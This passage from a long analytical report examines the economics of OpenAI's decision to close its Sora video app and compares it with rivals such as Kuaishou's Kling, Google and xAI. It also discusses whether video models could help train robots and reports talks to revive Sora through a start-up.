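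The $1 million figure is therefore compatible with Mathivanan's $1.30 per clip, the API prices and Peebles's remark. Sora could not have cost $15 million a day in early 2026, because it had too few users to make that many clips. Forbes may have been roughly right about the cost of a clip but badly wrong about the number of clips. Its figure is higher partly because it was writing near the app's peak, before OpenAI cut the free allowance. But daily use only halved between the peak and early 2026, which is too small a drop to explain the difference between $15 million and $1 million.

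### A large loss for the app, a small one for OpenAI

Sora's reported loss of $1 million a day works out to $2 a day for each of its 500,000 daily users, or about $60 a month for someone who used the app every day. A ChatGPT Plus subscription, which included Sora, cost $20 a month. To cover the loss with subscriptions alone, OpenAI would have needed another 1.5 million people to pay for Plus because of Sora, three times the app's daily users. In January, people spent about $12,000 a day in the app, just over 1% of the reported loss.

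That comparison leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions, which brought in most of Sora's income. How much subscription income to credit to Sora is partly a matter of judgement, because a Plus subscriber paid one fee for the chatbot, images, coding help and video. OpenAI could reasonably have credited Sora with all of the $20 from someone who subscribed just to make clips, and with nothing from someone who tried it once. It is unclear what rule, if any, the Journal's source used to divide the fees.

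Sora's losses were small relative to OpenAI's finances. At $1 million a day, they would total $365 million a year, about 1% of the $34 billion that the company reportedly spent in 2025 and less than 2% of the $21 billion gap between that spending and its $13 billion in revenue. In 2026, as Stan noted, OpenAI raised $122 billion in one funding round, enough to cover Sora's losses at that rate for more than 300 years.

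These percentages are based on figures from different periods. The app existed for only the last three months of 2025, and the Journal's figure probably describes early 2026, when OpenAI's total spending was likely higher. The percentages also measure Sora's loss, which is net of income, against OpenAI's total spending. Using Sora's full cost would give a somewhat higher share, but that cost is unknown.

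Training is the largest cost that these figures may leave out. None of the estimates per clip includes it, and the Journal did not say whether its figure did. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, counted Sora Turbo, the version released in December 2024, among the significant models when it estimated what OpenAI spent on final training runs. OpenAI also had to pay for training Sora 2, including the experiments and failed attempts that come before a final run, and it was about to train a successor when it decided to close Sora. If the $1 million covered only running the app and the API, staying in video cost OpenAI much more than that.

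Sora's daily cost is also a poor measure of how much OpenAI gained by closing it. At $2 per chip per hour, $1 million a day would rent about 21,000 chips around the clock, and at $8 it would rent about 5,000. OpenAI probably kept paying for most of them after the closure, because companies usually commit to data-centre capacity for years. In that case the closure would have saved little money but freed several thousand chips for other work, which is how OpenAI described the decision.

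Sora therefore lost money, but OpenAI could have covered the losses for years if chips had been plentiful, and its investors had larger losses to worry about. Sora's cost supports the explanation that chips were scarce better than the explanation that the app was draining OpenAI's cash. It also supports the app's critics, because people paid so little for clips that it was hard to cover the cost of even a cheap chip.

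### Accounts that OpenAI has not published

Better figures may eventually come from OpenAI's preparations to sell shares. In June 2026, the company said it had confidentially filed for a share sale, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. American rules let a company submit a draft prospectus, with audited accounts, for regulators to review in private, but the company must publish it at least 15 days before it starts formally presenting the shares to investors.

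OpenAI does not appear to have published the document by early December 2026. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that the company has put the sale off until 2027 and that Altman told Fortune it would not rush. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked the delay to concern about the pace of AI development. OpenAI is meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion privately. It lowered its target from $30 billion in September because investors showed less interest than expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

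A published prospectus would replace the Financial Times' figures for total spending with audited ones, and would probably show how much OpenAI pays for computing. It may not show what Sora cost, because companies have to report separately only on their main lines of business, and Sora's losses, equal to about 1% of OpenAI's spending, could easily be included in a larger total. The most useful detail would be any charge OpenAI recorded for closing Sora, or a breakdown of computing costs between training models and serving users.

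## Whether video generation pays for companies that stayed

Customers pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI video, but the company with the most detailed published figures has been spending far more than it takes in. The record since March 2026 does not neatly fit either of two explanations for Sora's closure. OpenAI's rivals should have cut back as well if nobody could make money from video generation, and the companies that stayed should have done well if the trouble lay in OpenAI's own position.

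Kuaishou, which trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange, has disclosed some of the sales and losses of its video business, Kling. Google and xAI sell video as a small part of much larger businesses, so it is harder to tell whether video is profitable for them.

### Kling's sales

The table converts yuan at 6.8 to the dollar, roughly the rate Kuaishou used when it announced outside funding for Kling in July 2026. The figure for the 2025 quarter comes from The Standard's *Kuaishou Technology posts 167pc rise in net profit for nine months*. The figures for the full year and the first quarter of 2026 come from 界面新闻's *估值180亿美元！快手可灵AI融资30亿美元，腾讯阿里等加持* (2026), and the second-quarter figure comes from TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026).

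| Period | Kling's revenue | In dollars | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 300 million yuan | $44 million | – |
| All of 2025 | About 1.1 billion yuan | $160 million | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over 650 million yuan | $96 million | Over 300% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Over 850 million yuan | $125 million | Over 200% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Not published | – | – |

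Kuaishou had not expected its Kling AI video generator to earn this much. *China's Kuaishou Says Kling AI Video Generator to Earn Over USD140 Million* (Lv, 2025) reports that the company's first target for 2025 was $60 million, which it had raised to $140 million by November.

Kling's growth seems to have slowed sharply in the spring of 2026. Its annualised revenue in March was close to $500 million, or about $42 million a month, and its second-quarter revenue also averaged about $42 million a month. DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* (2026) reported that brokers expected third-quarter revenue to be flat at around 850 million yuan. If the brokers were right, Kling's monthly sales hardly changed for half a year.

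OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March, just as this plateau began, so Kling got no obvious boost from the loss of a competitor. Companies using the Sora API could wait until September to switch, and they could then choose Seedance 2.0 instead of Kling.

Kuaishou published Kling's revenue for each of the previous two quarters but not for the third. Its chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, told investors that billings had risen since Kling 4.0 opened to everyone on 15 October, with growth from both API customers and professional subscribers (罗, 2026, *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*). He was describing the weeks after the quarter ended, and the reports of his remarks include no amount.

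Kuaishou reports Kling together with e-commerce and games as "other services", where revenue grew by only 1.5%, or about 90 million yuan. If Kling's revenue was 850 million yuan, it rose by about 550 million, so revenue from the rest of the category must have fallen. Kling's revenue could therefore be well above the previous year's despite the category's slow growth.

The same DoNews column wrongly credited Kling with a business called Wanqing, whose revenue rose nearly 90% in a quarter. Wanqing is Kuaishou's separate platform for running and customising AI models, as 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) shows.

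### A loss close to Sora's

Kling lost 500 million yuan in 2024 and 1.9 billion in 2025, according to 智通财经's *快手-W(01024)：初始投资者拟向北京可灵增资20.28亿美元* (2026). The figures are unaudited, and Kuaishou calculated them as if it had already moved all of Kling's business into one subsidiary. They imply that Kling spent about 2.70 yuan in 2025 for every yuan it earned.

Kling's 2025 loss comes to about $280 million, or roughly $770,000 a day. The Wall Street Journal's source put Sora's loss at about $1 million a day, so one of the most successful businesses in AI video was losing money nearly as fast as the product OpenAI abandoned. The gap may be larger than these figures suggest, because Kling's is a net loss for the whole business, which would normally include training and staff, while nobody has said whether Sora's does.

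Faster growth in 2026 did not end the losses. 每日经济新闻's *冲刺“全球视频大模型第一股”！* (2026), an investigation by a Chinese business newspaper, cites internal data showing a first-quarter pre-tax loss of several hundred million yuan. A person familiar with Kling told the newspaper that the company expected its first break-even quarter at the end of 2028. Kuaishou and Kling did not answer the newspaper's questions about these figures. The date is one person's account of a forecast, and a company that hopes to sell shares has little reason to make pessimistic forecasts.

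Kuaishou planned about 26 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) of capital spending in 2026, up from about 11 billion the year before, mostly on computing capacity for Kling and its other large models, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). Kling's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.5 billion yuan. The gap overstates Kling's costs relative to its revenue, because chips last for several years and Kuaishou also uses them for other things. Most of the spending fell in the first half, and Kuaishou now intends to rent more of the computing capacity that Kling uses.

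### A few large customers

Kling earned its money differently from the Sora app. In the first quarter of 2026, about 60% of its revenue came from its API, double the share a year earlier, according to internal data obtained by 每日经济新闻. A handful of very large customers provided more than 80% of that API revenue, or nearly half of Kling's total revenue. Customers outside China accounted for almost 80% of the total.

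Eight of Kling's ten largest API customers between January and May were foreign. They included AI video apps and companies that offer models from many developers through one service. These customers can easily send their users' prompts to a different model if it is cheaper or better. In April, three of the large foreign customers spent less with Kling because of competition.

Kling told the newspaper that it and these platforms depend on each other, since the platforms need good models and serve countless individual creators. That describes the market reasonably well but gives Kling little protection, because Kling has no direct relationship with those creators, and they will not notice much if a platform replaces it with Seedance.

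One technology investor, identified in the paper by a pseudonym, thought Kling would keep some of this business because ByteDance lacked the chips to serve everyone and had to put its own apps first. The investor also considered video one of the AI products with the clearest demand, apart from coding. OpenAI likewise put coding ahead of video when it moved its chips from Sora to Codex.

### The $18 billion valuation

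Investors were willing to fund years of losses. In July, Kuaishou announced that Kling would sell a sixth of itself for up to $3 billion, which valued it at about $18 billion. *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong* (Jiang, 2026) listed large technology companies, state investment funds and entertainment firms among the backers. The round closed on 30 October at 19.8 billion yuan, or about $2.9 billion, according to *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生* (李, 2026). Two investors failed to pay the full amount they had promised, and Kling released them from the rest, which totaled about 645 million yuan.

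The valuation is 36 times Kling's annualised revenue in March. It probably overstates what the investors thought the shares were worth, because they also got a guarantee. 界面新闻 reported that they can demand their money back, with 8% simple interest a year, if Kling has not listed on a stock exchange by 30 October 2031. After five years, the repayment would come to nearly 28 billion yuan. This makes the investment partly a loan, although the guarantee's value depends on Kling's ability to pay.

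Some of the buyers already had ties to Kuaishou, so their purchases are weaker evidence of Kling's value than an outsider's would be. These buyers include Tencent, one of Kuaishou's main shareholders, and companies linked to two of Kuaishou's independent directors.

Stock market investors seem to have been more sceptical. On 25 August, all of Kuaishou was worth about $18.3 billion, barely more than the $18 billion valuation of Kling alone. At that valuation, Kuaishou's stake of about two-thirds in Kling would have been worth about $12 billion, leaving only $6 billion for an app with more than 400 million daily users. Kuaishou (2026) had just reported a quarterly profit of 3.2 billion yuan, or about $470 million, after Kling's losses. Investors either placed a very low value on that profitable business or doubted that Kling was worth $18 billion.

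### How much Kling hurt its parent

Kuaishou lost 959 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a profit of 4.5 billion a year earlier. Its shares fell 11% the next day, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss*. The DoNews column on Kling's slowdown called the video generator the biggest drag on Kuaishou's profits.

Kuaishou's accounts suggest that falling gross profit hurt its results more than spending on Kling did. Gross profit fell by 4.2 billion yuan, as advertising revenue dropped 11% and live-streaming revenue 19%. Research spending rose by 1.5 billion yuan, which its finance chief attributed mainly to Kling and the training of its models, in remarks reported by 凤凰网's *从狂赚45亿到巨亏近10亿，互联网巨头股价大跌76%* (2026). The fall in gross profit may also include some of Kling's running costs. But even without the extra research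 spending, Kuaishou would have made only a small profit, far below the previous year's.

DoNews' *快手AI梦醒时分* (2026) interpreted the funding round as a way to get Kling's computing costs off Kuaishou's books. This was half right, because outside investors now supply much of the cash, but Kuaishou still controls Kling and has to include its losses in the group's results. Like OpenAI, Kuaishou found video expensive to keep alongside its other work. OpenAI is not known to have tried raising outside money for Sora while keeping control of it.

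### Google

When OpenAI announced the closure, Google's best video model was Veo 3.1, which it had released in October 2025. Developers paid 40 cents a second for the standard version with sound, a third more than they paid for Sora 2 Pro at 720p. Google has since added another video model, Gemini Omni.

Google offers video generation in several places where it already has customers. Subscribers can make clips in the Gemini app or in Flow, its tool for filmmakers. Businesses can buy access to the model, Veo, through Google's cloud service. YouTube creators have had a faster version of Veo inside Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, since September 2025. They can publish a clip there immediately to an existing audience, and Google can show advertisements beside it.

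Google has disclosed more about the use of its video tools than about their finances. In July 2025 it said that people had made over 70 million videos with Veo 3 in about two months, or roughly a million a day. That rate, reached before the Sora app existed, is in the same range as plausible estimates of Sora's later output. But the count doesn't measure how many people paid. Google's parent, Alphabet, does not report video generation as a separate business, and its paid AI plans also include Gemini, storage and other services.

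Alphabet had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, and a loss the size of Kling's would have been less than 0.1% of that. Google could therefore keep selling video generation at a loss for as long as it thought the feature helped YouTube, its cloud business or its subscriptions.

Google's decision to keep making video weakens one version of OpenAI's argument, because Google was also short of chips and could have used them for language models and coding tools instead. Unlike OpenAI, though, Google designs many of its own chips, which may make each clip cheaper, and owns a video platform, which makes each clip more useful.

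### xAI and the Grok scandal

xAI, which has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, built video into its Grok chatbot under the name Grok Imagine. It competed on price, charging developers about a seventh as much per minute as OpenAI did for Sora 2 Pro.

In early February 2026, xAI said that people had made more than a billion videos with Grok Imagine in 30 days. At the 7 cents a second that xAI charged developers, a billion six-second clips would have cost about $420 million. Most users paid far less, because they made their clips for free or as part of a subscription. Either the clips cost xAI very little to produce or it was giving away a great deal of computing, so the claim doesn't show whether the product made or lost money.

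That same winter, xAI had a worse scandal than any Sora caused. From late December 2025, people on X used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images, which Grok posted in public replies. In January, X restricted image generation in those replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

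xAI did not leave the market. It opened an API for Grok Imagine before the end of January, released a new version with ten-second clips days later, and was still selling video to developers in the summer. If legal and reputational trouble were enough to make a company give up this kind of product, xAI had much more reason to do so than OpenAI, which had already settled its worst disputes and signed Disney.

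The case is an imperfect test because most of the abuse involved still images, and OpenAI kept its own image generator when it closed Sora. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has also tolerated far more public outrage than a company trying to win cautious business customers could. But X's response shows that charging was an option between free use and closure. Charging for a tool discourages some abuse, makes the people responsible easier to trace and reduces the demand for chips.

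### Runway, Higgsfield and double counting

Smaller companies have no search engine or rocket business to fund them, so they have to persuade customers or investors that video will pay. Most of the published figures about them come from the companies themselves and their investors.

Runway, which makes its own video models and sells them to filmmakers and advertisers, announced in February 2026 that it had raised $315 million at a valuation of $5.3 billion. Less than a year earlier, investors had valued it at a little over $3 billion. The funding shows that Runway could still raise money shortly before OpenAI left, but it doesn't show that the company was profitable.

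Higgsfield was valued at about $1.3 billion in January 2026 and said its annualised revenue had reached $200 million. It runs a different kind of business, selling marketers and creators a single subscription to many companies' models, including Kling, Veo and, while it was available, Sora 2. It doesn't have to pay to train those models, but it has to pay their owners for many of the clips its customers make.

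Adding revenue from companies like this to that of the model makers counts some spending twice. Suppose a marketer pays a video app $100 and the app pays Kling $60 for the clips. The app reports $100 of revenue and Kling reports $60, but the marketer has spent only $100. Because so much of Kling's income comes from other AI platforms, lists of companies' annualised revenue make the market look bigger than it is.

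### Who pays, and for what

The businesses with documented revenue mostly sell video to people who use it in their work. Kling sells subscriptions, extra credits and business contracts, according to Sacra. Customers who make more clips generally pay more, so heavy use raises revenue as well as costs. Cheng has concentrated on professional users, promoting Kling at the Toronto film festival's new market and describing its use in a feature-length animation (transcript in ITBear's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026)).

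Casual users bring in very little by comparison. Sacra, which produces estimates for investors, put Kling's revenue at about $4 a year for each of its more than 60 million registered creators. Nearly half of Kling's revenue came from a few companies, so the typical user must have paid much less than $4, and often nothing.

With a bundle such as ChatGPT Plus or a Google AI plan, by contrast, the company collects the same fee however many clips a subscriber makes, within limits. It therefore gains most from people who like having video but rarely use it, unlike the Sora app's keenest users, who used it often.

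Advertising can work when a company owns the platform where people watch. Kuaishou benefits indirectly from AI-made short dramas, which people watch in instalments of a few minutes. The number of short dramas active on its app each day, including those made without AI, rose by more than 350% between January and September 2026. Advertising spending by the entertainment businesses behind them more than doubled in a year, 第一财经 reported. Kuaishou credited AI with making some of these shows cheaper to produce. Its total advertising revenue still fell, partly because free dramas on a competing app were drawing viewers away.

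No company, including Meta, has shown that a free feed devoted to AI video can cover its costs. OpenAI chose this format for the Sora app, though it had the least evidence of financial success.

### What OpenAI gave up

The market OpenAI left has real sales, but they are small by its standards. A forecast from Intel Market Research, quoted by 界面新闻, put worldwide sales of tools that turn text or images into video at $1.23 billion in 2025. Estimates of young markets are often unreliable, and this one may leave out video that companies sell inside larger subscriptions. Still, OpenAI took in more than that every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

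If OpenAI had kept Sora and built it into a business as large as Kuaishou's Kling, it would have added about $500 million, or 1%, to OpenAI's annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion. Kling's experience suggests that Sora would also have kept losing money for two years or more. Kling's sales mattered more to Kuaishou, whose advertising and live-streaming businesses were shrinking.

This makes OpenAI's choice easier to defend but does not prove it was right. That depends on how much a chip earns making video compared with running Codex, and none of these companies publishes that figure. Kling could earn a good margin on each clip and still lose money overall because of training costs, and the same may have been true of OpenAI's API.

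The companies that stayed also differ from OpenAI in ways that limit any comparison. Google has YouTube, Kuaishou has its own video app, and Runway has no other business. Kling is the closest example of what a Sora for professionals might have become. It has plenty of demand and a few powerful customers, but it is not expected to make a profit before the end of 2028, two years after OpenAI hoped to go public.

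## Whether OpenAI left video or only the consumer product

OpenAI stopped selling video entirely, but it said in March 2026 that the Sora team would continue doing research. If OpenAI still had a use for video models, perhaps in training robots, it gave up only a product that needed too many chips. Ending the research as well would probably mean it had concluded that other models would serve its purposes better.

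### What a video model could teach a robot

OpenAI's case for world simulation is that a model can't predict video well without learning something about how objects move. A convincing clip of a glass sliding off a table has to show the glass falling. Bill Peebles, then head of Sora, told Sequoia Capital that language models had developed internal models of the world by learning to predict text, and that video models were doing the same more directly because they learn from recordings of the world.

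OpenAI argued in its 2024 technical report that such abilities appeared simply because it had trained Sora at a large scale. Nobody had programmed rules about three-dimensional space, yet objects stayed consistent in their movement as the camera moved around them. When a prompt mentioned *Minecraft*, Sora could generate the game's world while controlling the player. But OpenAI supported the argument with selected examples and did not measure how often Sora got the physics right.

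A robot needs a different kind of prediction from the one Sora made. Reading the vertical bar as "given", the two tasks are:

Video generator: P(frames | written prompt)

World model for a robot: P(next frames | past frames, action)

A robot with such a model could plan by predicting the results of its actions. Before picking up a cup, it could generate the likely result of several grips and choose one that holds. It could also practise thousands of times in generated scenes without breaking anything.

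This would help with the shortage of data that ended OpenAI's first robotics effort. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led it, said in 2021 that OpenAI had disbanded the team because there was too little robotics data to keep scaling up training, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026). Videos of people handling objects are much more common than recordings of robots doing so.

Ordinary video shows a hand lifting a cup but not how hard the fingers press, so a developer still needs some recordings from real robots to connect actions with their results. Mistakes also build up. If a model gets each second right 95% of the time, it gets ten seconds in a row right only about 60% of the time.

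A model that shows failed actions succeeding would also train robots badly. If every missed basketball shot bent towards the hoop, a robot practising in that simulation would learn that any throw works. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it similarly said that a useful simulator has to model failure as well as success.

Peebles thought Sora 2 needed one more large improvement before it would be useful for scientific experiments. He also said the team sometimes chose training data to make the model more fun. People loved generating anime, for instance, but a model learns little about aerodynamics from a flying dragon. Closing the app could therefore have helped the research, since the team no longer had to please the app's users.

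### How well video models understand physics

Motamed and colleagues tested video models against real events in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 scenarios, such as a rubber duck interrupting a row of falling dominoes, twice each from three angles, for a total of 396 videos. They gave each model either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, and had it generate the next five seconds. They then compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real videos. They set 100% as the similarity between two real recordings of the same event, since even those never match exactly.

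The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5% after seeing the opening seconds. Runway's Gen-3 scored 22.8% from a single picture, and the first-generation Sora scored 10%, the lowest of all. Yet Sora's clips looked the most realistic. Another AI model, asked to pick out the generated clip from a pair, identified Sora's only 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model can therefore learn to make realistic video without learning to predict what will happen next.

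The test disadvantaged Sora in some ways. A single picture does not show how fast something is moving, and a clip could lose marks for showing an outcome that was possible but did not happen. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and a Google model came first. The researchers tested Sora before Sora 2 existed, and models have since improved. Sand.ai reported in 2025 that its MAGI-1 model scored about 56% when given the opening seconds and 30% when given a single picture.

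In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues tested whether video models learn general laws or copy familiar examples. They trained models on simulated videos of simple shapes that moved and collided according to exact rules. The models predicted motion almost perfectly at speeds within their training range, but their errors were about ten times as large at speeds outside it. Using bigger models or more videos did little to reduce those errors. But the models did get better at unfamiliar combinations of familiar objects when the training videos included more combinations.

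These results give OpenAI's argument some support, because a robot in a kitchen mostly encounters new arrangements of familiar things. But the models in this experiment were much smaller than Sora and were trained on very simple videos, so the results may not apply fully to commercial systems.

### Google DeepMind's Genie

Google DeepMind has publicly shown more progress than OpenAI towards a world model that responds to actions. It presented Genie 3 in August 2025, eight weeks before OpenAI released Sora 2. Genie 3 generates a scene that a user can move through in real time, at 24 frames a second and 720p, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Google DeepMind also had a software agent pursue goals inside these scenes, which is a step towards training robots there. In February 2026, Waymo, a driverless car company with the same parent as Google, said it had built a driving simulator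 on Genie 3.

Sora 2 could not respond to a user in this way, and OpenAI has not released an interactive world model. Google and China's PixVerse both had one before Sora closed. Tim Brooks, who led the first Sora with Peebles, left OpenAI in October 2024 to work on video generation and world simulation at Google DeepMind.

### What happened to the Sora team

On 17 April 2026, nine days before the app closed, Peebles announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Kevin Weil, who ran its science programme, announced his departure the same day, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported.

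In a farewell note quoted by The Verge, Peebles thanked OpenAI's leaders for letting the team explore ideas away from its "mainline roadmap". He wrote that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term", by which he seems to have meant encouraging a variety of projects. He credited Altman with understanding this, though OpenAI had decided weeks earlier to concentrate on fewer things. OpenAI did not link his departure to a wider retreat from video, and had not said whether Sora's technology might return in another product, according to eWEEK's *Bill Peebles Leaves OpenAI After Sora Shutdown* (2026).

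OpenAI then seemed to invest heavily in robots. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that Altman announced a group called OpenAI Robotics around the start of June, with 19 job openings. By 19 September, a search for "robotics" on OpenAI's careers page found 27 positions, up from 11 in May. They included jobs designing gears, managing suppliers and collecting data from robots at work. 虎嗅 concluded that OpenAI wanted to produce the physical data it had lacked in 2021, which suggests that OpenAI did not expect video alone to be enough.

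On 13 November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI had broken up the team. It had lasted 166 days. Its researchers joined the teams working on OpenAI's main models, and its hardware staff joined the applied division. A spokesperson said that robotics remained central to OpenAI's long-term vision, according to Techkoll's *OpenAI upplöser sitt robotteam för andra gången* (2026). 宋 wrote that OpenAI still planned to show its own robot in 2027.

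It is unclear how many of the researchers came from Sora. OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from the team's world simulation work since the closure. That is only weak evidence that the work stopped, since companies often keep research secret, but OpenAI had been quick to show earlier versions of Sora.

### Robots without a video model

OpenAI reorganised its robotics work after its general-purpose models proved unexpectedly good at controlling robots. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the following week one of its robotics employees connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, considered the result after five attempts astonishingly good.

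Nvidia then tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated object-handling tasks for robots. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* that an agent running Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for specialised robotics models. 宋 noted that this score relied on a setup using Codex. Astra reached 66.3% when it generated its output directly, still well above the specialised models.

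The result weakens the case for keeping a separate video model. Greg Brockman had defended closing Sora by saying it was on a different branch of technology from GPT. OpenAI's main stated reason for continuing that branch was robotics, and by the autumn GPT was making progress on robotics too. Song also mentioned that OpenAI had skipped distilling an internal video model, which normally means training another model to reproduce what the first has learned. If so, OpenAI may have dropped the most direct way to turn its video research into a working robot.

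Video models may still be useful despite this success in a simulator. O’Shei pointed out that a large model in a distant data centre may respond too slowly for a factory, and that a robot needs reliable controls even when its connection fails. 虎嗅 reported that in another set of tests, GPT-6 did well on rough movements but succeeded only 10% of the time at fitting puzzle pieces, which takes precise contact and control of force. A video model wouldn't necessarily do better, because video does not record force.

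### The start-up and the talks about Sora

In September 2026, Peebles was starting a video company with Jeffrey Katzenberg, who once ran Disney's film studio and later co-founded DreamWorks, and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. Katzenberg and Jaswa had founded the investment firm WndrCo together. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that the start-up would train its own video models and try to win over filmmakers. 界面新闻's *Jeffrey Katzenberg与前Sora负责人计划创办AI视频初创公司* (2026) dated the report to 9 September.

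Katzenberg described a somewhat different plan two weeks later. He told Waxman (2026), in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*, that he wanted to make high-quality films and television programmes with AI, and argued that cheaper production would lead to more films and more jobs. A studio that makes its own films would need different staff and customers from a company that sells tools to other filmmakers, although one company could do both.

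On 12 October, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up about reviving Sora. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the start-up would get enough access to Sora to customise it heavily, and would sell software or other services based on it. OpenAI would receive shares in return.

The companies had not settled whether the start-up would get Sora's weights, which would let it run Sora on its own chips, retrain it and keep using it even if OpenAI lost interest again. Otherwise, OpenAI would probably have to run the model itself or keep control of the computers running it, and the start-up would depend on a supplier that had already closed the product once.

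AI companies usually guard the weights of their best models closely. 智东西 noted that Peebles already knew how OpenAI had built and trained Sora, so OpenAI had less to hide from him than from most buyers. But other people would also have access to the weights, and investors in a start-up often expect to sell it eventually, perhaps to one of OpenAI's rivals.

The size of OpenAI's stake was also unknown, and neither side had commented publicly. The start-up was separately seeking a large investment from firms including Andreessen Horowitz. On 24 October, The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*, about a "quiet renaissance" in AI video, still described the company as a new venture. The two sides do not appear to have announced an agreement by early December 2026.

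### A valuable technology or an abandoned one

The talks could mean that Sora's technology was still valuable and that OpenAI lacked only the chips and the interest to use it. They could also mean that OpenAI was getting rid of an abandoned model cheaply.

| What happened | If OpenAI still valued Sora | If OpenAI was disposing of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discussed taking shares | It wanted part of any future profit | A young company could offer little else |
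| Peebles's company was interested | The person who knew Sora best thought it was worth adapting | Few other buyers could have made use of it |
| The talks became public after the API had closed | OpenAI had first freed the chips it needed | It had already let its customers go |
| OpenAI had not agreed to hand over the weights | It had something worth protecting | It protects the weights of most of its models |

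Peebles's interest is good evidence that Sora was worth something. He knew its faults, and his company had been planning to train its own models. Starting from Sora could save the company a long and expensive training run, even if it had to improve the model a great deal to compete with newer ones. But Sora could be useful to a company making tools for filmmakers and still be of no use to OpenAI.

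The possible proceeds would hardly matter to OpenAI. If investors valued the start-up at $1 billion and OpenAI received 10% of it, the stake would be worth $100 million on paper, about as much as OpenAI took in each day in the third quarter. A deal would be attractive mainly because it would cost OpenAI so little, especially if the start-up paid for the chips. That is consistent with OpenAI thinking the asset has some value but not wanting to spend anything on it.

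OpenAI probably had not planned all along to revive Sora. A company that expected to pass a product to a partner would normally try to keep its customers. Instead, OpenAI told developers in March to leave, suggested no replacement, and closed the API 18 days before news of the talks came out. The opportunity for the talks therefore seems to have arisen after Peebles founded his company.

OpenAI probably still saw some value in video models when it closed Sora. It named a use for the research, and its reason for that use predated the app. Its commitment to that research has since become much harder to see, because Peebles has left, the robotics group has gone and general models have taken over some of the work that video models were meant to help with. The terms of any deal would show more clearly what OpenAI still wants from Sora, particularly whether it keeps the right to use the start-up's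 improvements in its own research.
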